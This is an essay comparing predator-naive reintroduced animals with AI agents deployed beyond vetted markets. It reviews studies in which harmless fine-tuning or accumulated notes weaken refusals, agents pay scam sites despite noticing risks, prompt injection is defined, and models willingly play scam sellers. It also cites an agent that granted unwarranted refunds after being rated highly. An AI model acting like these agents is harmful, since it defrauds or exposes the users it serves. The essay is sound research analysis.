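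The researchers first filmed 36 bilbies as they came out of an artificial burrow into a small pen. For the first five minutes, bilbies from the cat paddock moved less and spent more time under cover than the others. By the last five minutes of the 15-minute period, the groups behaved alike, perhaps because nothing bad had happened.

Then the researchers fitted 21 bilbies from each population with radio transmitters and moved them to a third paddock, where cats were more numerous.

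| | Bilbies that had lived with cats | Bilbies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the first week | 14% | 43% |
| Died within 40 days (known fates only) | 33% | 71% |

All the deaths were consistent with cat attacks, and every carcass carried cat DNA. The 40-day figures leave out the 12 of 42 bilbies whose transmitters fell off, so they probably overstate the death rate in both groups. An analysis that counted those animals as alive until their transmitters fell off still found a difference between the groups, though it was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042).

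The experiment had one paddock of each kind, so the populations may have differed in ways unrelated to cats. For example, the cat paddock also held rabbits, while the other generally did not. Although the exposed bilbies were warier, they used no more burrows than the others, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They did share burrows more often, which the researchers had not expected.

Burrowing bettongs, small relatives of the kangaroo, shared the paddock with the cats. They too became warier, and were harder for people to approach than bettongs that lived without cats. Whether such changes keep bettongs alive seems to depend on how many predators they face. *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial*, by Bannister, Letnic and colleagues, examined which bettongs survived after release into places with low and moderate numbers of predators. An animal's traits influenced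 its survival only where predators were scarce.

Forty days is also a short test, even if it covers the most dangerous period, and stopping early can miss later deaths. *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard* reports that captive-bred juveniles released in Uzbekistan survived into late autumn almost as well as wild ones, but that only 23% lived beyond their first full migration, compared with 37% of wild birds.

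### Whether exposed animals learn or the careless ones die

Bilbies that had lived with cats may have survived better because they had learned to be careful, or because the cats had already eaten the careless ones. Ross and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and the value of the method depends heavily on the answer.

Suppose that bilbies don't learn. Each one is either careless, and certain to die within 40 days of meeting many cats, or wary, and certain to survive. Based on the death rate of the unexposed bilbies, 71 of every 100 are careless and 29 are wary. For the death rate after release to fall to 33%, the cats in the training paddock must first kill about 57 of the careless animals. When managers release the remaining 43, the 14 careless bilbies die and the 29 wary ones survive, as many as if managers had released all 100 without training.

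In this example, exposure only makes the deaths happen earlier, so it looks like a success to anyone who counts deaths from the day of release. But if bilbies learn from close calls, exposure saves animals that would otherwise have died.

Removing careless animals can still be worthwhile if the wary ones then breed and their young inherit the wariness. The real bilbies had two years to breed, and camera records suggest that their numbers in the cat paddock rose during the experiment, so the cats were evidently not killing them faster than the population could replace them. Bilby remains in the cats' droppings and stomachs confirm some deaths, but nobody knows how many, so the deaths can't be weighed against the better survival after release.

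As with the gazelles, researchers could detect learning by testing the same individuals twice, here before and after they live with predators. To detect selection, they can track features that experience is unlikely to alter, such as body proportions. Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*, tracked physical and behavioural traits during long exposure to a new predator and reported signs of selection. Learning and selection may well both occur, with learning perhaps more important in social species and selection in solitary ones.

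Selection has another drawback for a small population, because every death removes some genetic variety. Moseby and colleagues accept this but argue that losing some variety is better than failing to re-establish a wild population at all, and that a population that eventually grows large will regain some. They also acknowledge the ethical objection that managers would knowingly expose individual animals to suffering and death. They argue that recovering the species justifies this, but people who give more weight to the welfare of individual animals may disagree.

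To limit losses, Ross and colleagues suggest that managers could expose only part of a population to predators and then return the survivors to the rest, in the hope that their genes or habits spread. They also warn against exposing some species at all, particularly small ones that cats kill easily and those that have been isolated from predators for a very long time.

### Fences and predator control

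There is a strong case for keeping predators away permanently instead of training animals to survive them. Of 380 translocations in Australia between 1880 and 2009, only 123 succeeded, and introduced predators contributed to 80% of the failures among mammals. Behind Arid Recovery's fences, 67 bilbies released between 2000 and 2005 had grown to a population of about 500 by 2016. No training method has produced comparable results for Australian mammals where cats and foxes are abundant.

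But in a fenced area without predators, prey can multiply until they strip the vegetation and starve, so managers may have to feed or cull them. Moseby and colleagues complain that such sanctuaries end up more like zoos than ecosystems. The animals may also become less wary with each generation, as the island quolls did, which makes them less suitable for release elsewhere and more vulnerable if a predator gets in.

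The French hamster programme surrounds its release fields with electric fences during the breeding season. Survival has generally improved, but in some years up to 91% of the hamsters still died within four months. Birds of prey flew in, some ground predators got past the fences, and some hamsters wandered out to places with little cover.

Outside fences, managers can poison, trap or shoot predators, but they have to keep doing it, and their funding can stop at any moment. These methods may also become less effective, because the predators that survive tend to be the ones that avoid bait or traps. Reducing the number of predators may not be enough. In the Gibson Desert, individual cats ruined a large reintroduction of mammals despite intensive control. In *Release techniques and predation in the introduction of houbara bustards*, Combreau and Smith (1998) found that predators killed bustards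 at the same rate in 1994, when the project was controlling feral cats and other predators, as in 1993, when it was not.

Moseby and colleagues want to keep predator numbers down while prey become better at avoiding the predators that remain. The bettong results fit this plan, because better-equipped bettongs had an advantage only where predators were scarce. Moseby says in the British Ecological Society's *Predator exposure can help vulnerable species survive in the wild* that native species may need "decades or even centuries" to develop the skills to cope with feral cats and foxes.

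## How market protection could leave AI agents without defences

Applying the animal evidence to AI agents means first deciding what each part of an animal's life corresponds to in a market. These are the closest matches:

| Released animals | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Individual | One agent, working for one user or firm |
| Generation | Model version |
| Inheritance | Weights and instructions that the developer keeps for the next version |
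| Predator | Hostile counterparty |
| Death | A loss, or withdrawal of the agent |
| Release | Deployment outside the protected market |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they largely determine how the model behaves. Instructions are text that the agent receives every time it runs, such as a rule to look up a seller's address before paying. Developers often build a new version of an agent from the old one's weights and instructions, so the new version can inherit any wariness in them.

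Death is the weakest part of the comparison between released animals and AI agents. A hawk that kills a parrot removes it from the flock, but an agent that loses $50 to a scammer keeps running as before. The loss affects later trades only if someone notices it and then retrains the agent, rewrites its instructions or withdraws it.

An agent may never acquire a defence because nobody tries to exploit it during training, which resembles the upbringing of the captive parrots. It may also acquire a defence and then lose it through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) if those examples are all harmless. This is more like the loss of defences under relaxed selection, though it can happen much faster.

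### Training that contains no exploitation

Developers often turn a language model into an agent by fine-tuning it on records of completed tasks. According to *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025), they typically collect these records under ordinary conditions, where the agent meets nothing risky. A model trained on them sees many examples of filling in an order form but none of a seller who lies. Research on interacting agents has had a similar gap. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier settings as mostly cooperative, with no incentive to exploit a partner.

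Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This could teach an agent to be wary, but only if trusting the wrong counterparty lowers its reward. Among honest traders, a trusting agent earns as much reward as a suspicious one, and perhaps slightly more because it skips checks.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Two agents bargain over cheap groceries. For a bag of rice, the buyer might be willing to pay up to $2.00 and the seller to accept anything above $1.00. In each round both make an offer and send a message, and they trade once the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's.

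The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer and rewarded it for its share of the gap between the two limits. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model. Training made the buyer a much tougher bargainer, and the average price in the situation it had trained for fell by 45% of the gap, or 45 cents on the bag of rice.

Another model then rated how readily the buyer believed claims it could not verify, on a scale from 0 to 4. When neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyer scored 0.11 points higher than the untrained one. The increase is small, but it recurred across about ten training runs.

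The buyer's training may explain this. The buyer became better at bargaining, but it always knew the seller's true limit during training, so it never had to judge whether the seller was lying about it.

But Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a model to play both buyer and seller against itself, and the result fits this explanation less well. The buyer often did not know the seller's limit, and the seller became less honest as training went on, yet the buyer still became more credulous, by about 0.15 points. Meeting dishonest sellers evidently does not always make an agent suspicious. One possible reason is that the sellers' messages had little influence on the price. The messages stayed bland while the offers became more aggressive, so a buyer could believe the messages and lose little.

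The researchers also trained sellers to bargain with an untrained buyer. With one of the two training methods, the average price ended up above the most the buyer was supposed to pay. The same buyer model had bargained without such losses when the seller was also untrained.

There is also evidence that training an agent for profit can make it harder to exploit more generally. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized model that learned to negotiate by trial and error continued to get good prices from hostile characters, and from stronger counterparties it had not met in training, where general-purpose models often failed. An agent may therefore not need to practise against every kind of opponent. But holding out for a good price is a different skill from noticing that a shop is fake, and an agent that can do the first can't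 necessarily do the second.

### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens a defence

The evidence for the second route comes mainly from a different defence. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that this defence was fragile in the models of the time. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten hostile examples, for under $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

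More relevant here, fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. New training may overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training a model to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

Newer work suggests "overwrite" is too strong a word. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused almost every harmful request. After training on only 100 harmless examples, some complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so the models had not become worse at everything.

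Guo and colleagues then looked for the missing defence inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they estimated after each layer whether the model was closer to refusing or complying. In the fine-tuned model, the signal to refuse still grew through the middle and late layers, but a signal to comply grew earlier and became stronger, so the model complied.

Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Even without more training, starting the model's answer with a refusal-style phrase could reduce successful attacks by 50%. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's knowledge of what is harmful largely intact but breaks the link between that knowledge and its answers.

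When Hahm and colleagues forced an agent to begin its answers with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task in their test, but its success on ordinary web tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3%. The phrase made the model refuse more of everything, so this result does not show that the model can still recognise harm. The readings from inside the model and its quick recovery are better evidence that it can.

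If Guo and colleagues are right, the fine-tuned models are more like the Yellowstone elk, whose wariness soon returned, than the island quolls, which had lost theirs. The damage would then be easy to repair if the developer knew about it, but a market without attackers gives the developer no reason to check for it.

The damage is also hard to prevent by choosing the examples carefully. Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen at random, or because they conflicted least with the safety training, did harm comparable to that of the few unusual, conflicting examples some researchers had blamed. Gentler fine-tuning methods helped at first but protected less as the amount of data grew.

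Hahm and colleagues studied the effect in agents. They fine-tuned three small models on harmless web tasks and tested them before and after.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

On these web tasks, only Llama fits the consistent trade-off the paper describes, in which agents become more capable and refuse less. The other two models rarely refused before fine-tuning and refused slightly more often after it, yet they completed far more harmful tasks, probably because they had become better at web tasks of any kind.

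The results for programming tasks are clearer. All five models that Hahm and colleagues tested on these tasks refused harmful requests less often after harmless fine-tuning, though the size of the drop varied greatly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40% to 37%. All five models are small or old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

A larger problem with applying this evidence to markets is that a model refusing harmful requests is resisting its own user, while an agent in a market has to resist the other side of the deal. Harmless fine-tuning might weaken one defence but not the other. None of these experiments checked this. A researcher could test an agent against dishonest sellers, fine-tune it on thousands of honest trades, and then test it again.

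Developers may well train agents on honest trades without intending any harm. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents generate data as they work, and developers use that data to improve them. In a protected market, nearly all of the data would record honest deals, so each round of improvement would fine-tune the agents on almost entirely harmless data.

### When a check is worth its cost

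A developer may also remove a defence deliberately, because it costs more than it saves. Suppose an agent can run a check on the seller before each trade, at a cost of c. Attacks come at a rate of p per trade, and the check stops a share d of them. A successful attack takes L, of which the platform refunds a share r. On average, the check then saves the party that bears the remaining loss this much per trade:

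p × d × (1 − r) × L

That party gains from keeping the check only if the saving is greater than c.

In an invented example, a check costs $0.02 per trade and stops 80% of attacks, and a successful attack takes $50. In the protected market, one trade in 1,000 is an attack and the platform refunds 90% of the loss. The check saves the operator an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $50 = $0.004 per trade, a fifth of what it costs, so the operator drops it.

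Outside the protected market, one trade in 50 is an attack and nobody refunds losses. The check now saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 1 × $50 = $0.80 per trade. An agent without it loses an average of $1.00 per trade, while an agent with it loses $0.20 to attacks the check misses and spends $0.02 on checking, for a total of $0.22.

The protected market differs from the outside in two respects, vetting and refunds, and it helps to separate them. This table shows what the check saves per trade under each combination:

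| | No refunds | 90% refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on 1 trade in 50 | $0.80 | $0.08 |
| Attack on 1 trade in 1,000 | $0.04 | $0.004 |

With these numbers, the operator would still pay for a $0.02 check if the market had only vetting or only refunds. If the market had both, the check would cost more than it saved. Adding a second protection to a market may therefore remove the incentive for defences quite suddenly.

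Refunds also leave the operator to decide whether to run the check, even though most of the benefit goes to the platform. In the protected market, the check would save $0.04 per trade, twice what it costs, but $0.036 of that would go to the platform through lower refunds. The operator decides based on the remaining $0.004. Economists call this moral hazard. A platform could deal with it by paying for the check itself, or by giving refunds only to agents that run one.

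Among other things, the model leaves out the cost of blocking honest sellers. If a check wrongly stops one trade in 200, and an average trade is worth $4 to the user, each check costs another $0.02 on average. In the market with vetting but no refunds, the check would then only break even.

The rate of attacks may also depend on what operators do. Scammers have more reason to target a market once its agents stop checking, and if they can get in, attacks should increase until checks are worthwhile again. Strict vetting keeps scammers out and so prevents this correction, which means the agents can remain defenceless for as long as the vetting works.

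Finally, some operators will keep a check even when removing it would save money, either out of caution or because it came with the model and nobody thought to remove it. Operators can easily delete a check from an agent's instructions, but they have no simple way to turn off general wariness in its weights. That wariness could still fade if a developer repeatedly selects or trains for agents that close deals quickly.

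### The money pump

An agent can also lose money without believing anything false. Suppose it owns good A, but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. A trader who knows this can sell it B for A and $1, then C for B and $1, then A for C and $1. The agent then owns A again but is $3 poorer, and it loses another $3 each time the trader repeats the cycle.

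Fraud rules would probably not catch this, because the trader told no lies and the agent accepted every swap. Honest merchants protect the agent only by not looking for the cycle.

Even a hostile trader has to find the cycle first. If an agent is inconsistent about just three goods out of 1,000, there are about 166 million possible sets of three to try. At $3 per cycle, a blind search would hardly pay unless the agent repeated the cycle many times or the trader could use it on many similar agents. But AI has made searching cheaper. The buyers in the coffee experiment had thousands of machine-generated strategies to try.

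Traders can't exploit some inconsistencies in an agent's preferences. When reporting to its user, an agent might prefer wording A to wording B, B to C, and C to A, but nobody can charge it for switching between them. The inconsistency could still matter to the user, who might get a different report each time.

Losing money to a pump also does not necessarily make an agent coherent. A developer who noticed the losses could add a rule that the agent must never pay to get back something it has just given up. The agent would then stop after two swaps, having lost $2, but its preferences would still be circular.

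Exposure to hostile counterparties removes only the inconsistencies that someone can find and profit from, and even then it may block the exploit but leave the inconsistency in place. An agent that has survived for years on the open web has probably lost the flaws that were most profitable to exploit, but its survival is much weaker evidence that it has lost the others.

### What trading experience does to people

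Economists have long disagreed about whether markets make people more consistent. Much of the evidence concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In a typical experiment, researchers give each person one of two goods at random and offer to swap it for the other. About half should accept, since about half will have received the good they like less, but usually far fewer do.

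In 2003 the economist John List tested traders of collectible sports cards and found that the most experienced ones did not have this bias. They made at least six trades a month and had typically done so for several years. If trading removes the bias, it evidently takes a lot of trading. But people who are naturally free of the bias might trade more or stay in the business longer. The bilby experiment left the same doubt about whether learning or selection was responsible.

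One solution is for the researcher to decide who gets experience. List and Millimet (2005) did this with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18 in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*. They tested whether each person's choices were consistent. If someone chooses A when B is affordable, and later chooses B when A is cheaper, no stable set of preferences explains both choices. This kind of inconsistency makes a money pump possible. Not everyone complied with their assignment, so List and Millimet estimated a range for the effect of experience instead of a single figure.

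In *The Market*, a study of more than 800 people, List and Millimet report that market experience makes preferences more consistent. This supports the view that people learn from trading, and that selection doesn't fully explain why experienced traders are more consistent.

It is less clear what they learn. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish two reasons someone might refuse a swap. They may not know which good they prefer (choice uncertainty), or they may be unsure about trading itself (trade uncertainty). Engelmann and Hollard thought trade uncertainty mattered more. In their experiment, people who had to give up what they owned in a series of exchanges no longer showed the bias.

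Someone who is unsure about a trade has good reason to keep what they own, because the other side may be cheating. The exchanges in the experiment were safe, and after several of them people stopped being reluctant to trade. This made them more rational by the usual standard, but it also looks rather like a hamster getting used to a stuffed fox, because their reluctance might have protected them in a market full of swindlers.

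The card traders also did not need to be exploited to change their behaviour. Engelmann and Hollard describe the card market as well functioning, and in other experiments people's buying and selling prices moved closer together with repeated trading even though nobody was exploiting the gap. Honest trade can evidently correct some mistakes, perhaps because people notice deals they regret missing. A sheltered agent could in principle learn the same way.

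Other biases have been harder to remove. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2003 that arbitrary numbers kept influencing what people would pay when the market was repeated. In 2002, List himself found that professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less than part of that set. So even professional traders can keep an inconsistency that a rival might profit from.

### What foreign competition does to factories

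Firms provide another test, because governments protect some of them with tariffs and later remove the tariffs. Tariffs protect firms from foreign competition, not fraud, so this is evidence about protection in general. The test is useful because economists can follow individual factories and see which improve and which close.

Chile greatly opened its economy to imports in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pavcnik (2002) tracked Chilean manufacturing plants in *Trade Liberalization, Exit, and Productivity Improvements*. If the least productive plants close, average productivity rises even when no plant has improved, so she used a method that corrects for plant closures.

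She found that plants' productivity grew 3% to 10% more in industries that competed with imports than in industries whose goods were not traded internationally. But improvement within plants accounted for only about a third of the 19% rise in manufacturing productivity. The rest came from productive plants surviving and expanding while weaker ones shrank or closed.

Colombia's experience was similar. *Trade Reforms and Market Selection* compares industries whose tariffs changed by different amounts. Where foreign competition increased more, low productivity became more likely to put a plant out of business. The plants that stayed open also became more productive.

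A factory that starts to export is perhaps a closer match for an animal after release, since it leaves its home market for an unfamiliar one. Garcia Marin and Voigtländer note strong evidence that exporters are more productive to begin with, but most studies find that exporting has no effect on productivity. The two economists suspect that the usual measure of productivity, which is based on revenue, misses gains that plants pass on to customers as lower prices.

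Firms that lose their protection therefore seem to adapt somewhat, but much of the gain comes from replacing weak firms. If AI agents followed the same pattern, much of any improvement on the open web would come from operators withdrawing the worst agents, which would do little for the users who had relied on them.

### How open the market's border is

In practice, an agent may move between the protected market and the outside world, doing most of its business on vetted platforms and occasionally buying from a stranger. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. A sandbox's permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside it can affect each other.

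Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly that trouble among AI agents could spread to the wider economy. Something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, could happen among these agents. For the comparison with released animals, it also matters that swindlers may enter the protected market and that agents may leave it to trade where swindlers are.

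Tomašev and colleagues point out that a completely sealed sandbox would be useless because its agents could do nothing for anyone outside it. They expect a large and very permeable agent economy to emerge by default. Permeability results from many people's choices, so no single company or regulator can set it. A developer who builds an agent for a protected market therefore cannot count on the market staying protected.

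In the cost model, if a share q of an agent's trades takes place outside the protected market, the check saves an average of q × $0.80 + (1 − q) × $0.004 per trade. The saving exceeds the check's $0.02 cost once q is above about 2%. If one trade in ten is outside, the check saves about $0.08 per trade, four times what it costs.

So a slightly leaky market might preserve a defence that a sealed one would eliminate. The proposal to let bilbies live with a few cats relies on a similar idea. But the leak helps only if the operator feels the outside losses and connects them with the missing check. If the border is closed while the developer builds and tests the agent, and opens a year later, the check will already be gone.

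An agent that could tell whether it was on a vetted platform would not need to compromise, because it could skip the check there and run it everywhere else. The developer would still have to build the check and test it against real or simulated attacks. The agent would also have to notice when it had left the platform, and scammers would have good reason to make fake shops look like part of it.

Tomašev and colleagues consider giving agents their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules. They propose this to partly insulate the wider economy, but it could also limit how much real money a swindled agent could lose. That would lower L in the cost model and give the operator less reason to pay for a check.

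They also expect that regulators in higher-risk sectors may require tests in a sealed sandbox before deployment. A sealed sandbox keeps the agent's mistakes from hurting anyone outside, and testers can still fill it with simulated swindlers. If they include only cooperative traders, an agent could pass every test without having to protect its user's money.

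## Where AI agents differ from captive-bred animals

The argument about sheltered agents has three premises: lacking a defence does not harm agents while they are protected, agents do not acquire or keep defences they do not need, and deployment elsewhere makes the lack harmful again. AI agents differ from captive-bred animals in at least five ways that affect these premises. Most of these differences favour the agents, but the kind of opponent they face does not.

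### Knowing about fraud and acting on it

A captive-bred parrot may know nothing about hawks, but a language model has been trained on many accounts of fraud before its first trade. This counts against the second premise, because the model can learn about cheating without being cheated.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful such knowledge is. The researchers built 363 scam websites, mostly from real reported ones, and sent agents running on six recent models to visit them. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams. They wrongly flagged at most 9% of legitimate sites, so they were not just calling everything a scam.

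The same agents did much worse when they had a task, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, they made the payment or took some other harmful final step in 11% to 35% of cases. Yet when asked directly, they recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it mentioned a specific risk first. One agent noted that a site required 200 rubles before it would release a 100-ruble bonus, and then paid. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason. The other agents may not have recognised the fraud while they were working, and asking them about scams wouldn't settle this, because the question itself would make them think about scams.

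On the three-level scale of naivety, these agents often recognised the threat (level 1) but failed to respond to it properly (level 2). Prior knowledge therefore weakens the second premise but does not refute it. The test may also overstate the agents' ability, because real scammers may hide the signs of fraud better. Each test site displayed a clear sign before the final step, and the researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites.

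The agents' knowledge was at least easy to activate. In three of the models, a one-sentence warning to check for scams cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by only three points. The elk's template was also recoverable, but through the loss of a calf, which is far more harmful than adding a sentence to an agent's instructions.

Researchers have found similar gaps outside fraud. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls the problem the knowing-doing gap. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* showed it too when it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

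In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a simple classifier using a small model's internal activity could separate hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes a gap of 53 percentage points, but that number means little because it comes from subtracting a detection rate from a score for how well the classifier ranks cases. The model may also have contained the information but had no way to use it.

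Reasoning before acting seems to help. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small maze. In a few cases it correctly reported a wall in its way and walked into it anyway. The researchers estimated how much the model lost by not choosing the best move given its apparent beliefs. When it reasoned first, this loss fell by 43%, although its beliefs about its position were no more precise. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that a reasoning model was less swayed by an extreme opening price. The gap between belief and action may shrink as models improve, but the ScamWorld agents also reasoned where their models supported it, and many still paid.

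### What happens to an unused defence

Animals can forget a danger within days. In *Growth rate and retention of learned predator cues by juvenile rainbow trout*, Brown, Ferrari and colleagues taught trout to fear the smell of pumpkinseed sunfish by pairing it once with trout skin extract. Some trout had plenty of food and grew fast, while others got a fifth as much and grew slowly. Both groups reacted to the smell the next day, but after eight days only the slow growers did. Forgetting may be useful to a fast-growing fish, because it soon becomes too big for some predators to swallow.

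The quality of a lesson also affects how long animals remember it. In *Uncertainty about old information results in differential predator memory in tadpoles* (2023), Crane, Achtymichuk and colleagues paired the smell of a salamander with alarm chemicals from injured tadpoles. Other tadpoles learned to fear the smell when the chemicals were up to an hour old, but nine days later only those that had learned from fresh chemicals still responded.

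A model's weights do not fade in this way. If an agent can spot a fake invoice today, the same weights with the same instructions and tools should let it spot the same invoice after five years of honest trade. This rules out one way the second premise could be true. The agent can lose the defence only if something changes, for example through harmless fine-tuning or a new version. The drawback of fixed weights is that the agent learns nothing about the new tricks scammers invent.

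Many agents also keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, which can change their behaviour while the weights stay the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build up such notes from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models they tested became less safe. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are some of the results for web tasks:

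| Model | Harmful requests carried out at first | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the notes evidently made the agents less safe, since longer instructions had almost no effect. The notes described how to complete tasks and gave no examples of when to stop. An agent's notes from a protected market would probably have the same bias. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer, but they then also refused some harmless requests.

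Like the fine-tuning experiments, this one did not test whether agents resist a dishonest seller. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent in a setting closer to a market. The agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The timing suggests that the agent learned from the rating to be too generous, though a single run cannot prove this.

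Developers can delete an agent's notes and get the original behaviour back. Nobody could do the same for the island quolls.

### Repairing a failed agent

Griffin and colleagues point out that antipredator behaviour has to work the first time an animal needs it. An agent that loses its user's money can work again the same day, and its developer can use the failure to improve every copy. This affects the third premise by limiting how long the restored cost lasts.

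Anthropic's shopkeeper, for example, lost money in its first phase, and employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic describes a second phase in a later report on *Project Vend* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, better tools and stricter procedures did most to make the shop profitable. The agent could now look up what each item had cost, and it had to research and calculate prices instead of guessing. It may have been as easy to persuade as before. The tools may have made up for a missing skill without teaching it, as supplied food did for the tamarins.

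A developer can sometimes fix a weakness before a customer loses money. OpenAI's *Hardening Atlas against prompt injection* describes an update to the agent in the company's web browser. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, so that the agent takes it as an instruction. OpenAI discovered a new class of these attacks through automated testing, then retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

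But identical copies also share weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile prompt could make every agent built on one model fail at once. By contrast, a hawk that learns to catch one naive crow will probably catch others nearby, but it cannot pass the technique to every hawk in Hawaii. If several agents built on the same model check each other's work, their agreement may look reassuring even when they have all made the same mistake.

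### What a slow patch costs

An invented example shows why the time needed for a repair matters so much. Suppose that 200,000 copies of an agent share a weakness. On the first day, scammers exploit it in 100 of them and take $50 from each, or $5,000 in total. If the number of attacks stays the same, the total loss after T days is:

$5,000 × T

If the scammers share the trick and the number of attacks doubles every day, the total loss is:

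$5,000 × (2^T − 1)

| Days until every copy has the patch | Loss with steady attacks | Loss with attacks doubling daily |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $155,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | $5,115,000 |

Patching in five days instead of ten halves the loss if attacks are steady and cuts it by 97% if they double daily. Attacks could not keep doubling for much longer than ten days, since by then the scammers would have robbed 102,300 agents, about half of the total. The patch time includes the days before anyone notices the problem, and those days may make up most of the patch time if users do not check small purchases.

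Using different models would limit the damage. Suppose the 200,000 agents run on ten unrelated models, 20,000 on each, and the trick works on only one. The scammers can then take at most $1 million, even if the patch takes ten days. If the patch takes five days, however, variety might not reduce the losses, because the scammers would have robbed only 3,100 agents by then, far fewer than the 20,000 vulnerable ones. This assumes that they can tell which agents are vulnerable. If they can't, most of their attempts fail and the trick spreads more slowly.

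Real models are related to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many agents will depend on a small number of similar models, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Switching to another company's model may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

Variety could also make faults harder to find. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine what happens when all employers use the same hiring algorithm. They warn against condemning this by quick analogy with single-crop fields, and point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision comes from one system. If the same is true of agents, an attack on a single widely used model might be larger, but developers might also patch the flaw sooner.

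### Opponents who search for weaknesses

Individual predators can learn to hunt a new kind of prey, and over generations predators evolve. But unlike foxes hunting bilbies, people attacking an AI agent can do something much like trying thousands of strategies on a copy of their target before they attack the real one, as the coffee experiment showed. They can then publish whatever works.

AI also makes fraud cheaper. Scams that earn a few dollars per victim used to be worthwhile only on a large scale, which meant paying many people to talk to victims. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ordinary AI models would do this work. In 1,200 conversations, ten models played a seller who offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery. The same models also played the buyers. The instructions used no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

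The models were able and often willing to run the scam. Only the most guarded type of buyer stopped the scam, and the most willing sellers succeeded even with that type by inventing an identity. In 472 conversations the seller recognised that it was taking part in a scam, which usually made it stop. Models also played the buyers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people would pay, but it may be a fair guide to what happens when one agent buys from another.

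Defenders can search for attacks too, as OpenAI's automated testing shows, and they have advantages over attackers. They can retrain the model, and a company that runs an agent for millions of people can look for signs of a new attack across all of its users. The programmer Simon Willison welcomes this monitoring but notes that it comes too late for the first victims. He also argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

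Sharing information helps only if agents use it. In the simulated used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), dishonest sellers had clearly worse reputations than honest ones, but buying agents did not consistently act on the difference.

The third premise is stronger for AI agents because they can face deliberate attackers. The danger to an agent that leaves a protected market may grow as attackers study it, so good results in the first month are weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a released animal. The gazelles are a partial exception, since their main danger also came from people and arrived late.

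### Protections that continue after deployment

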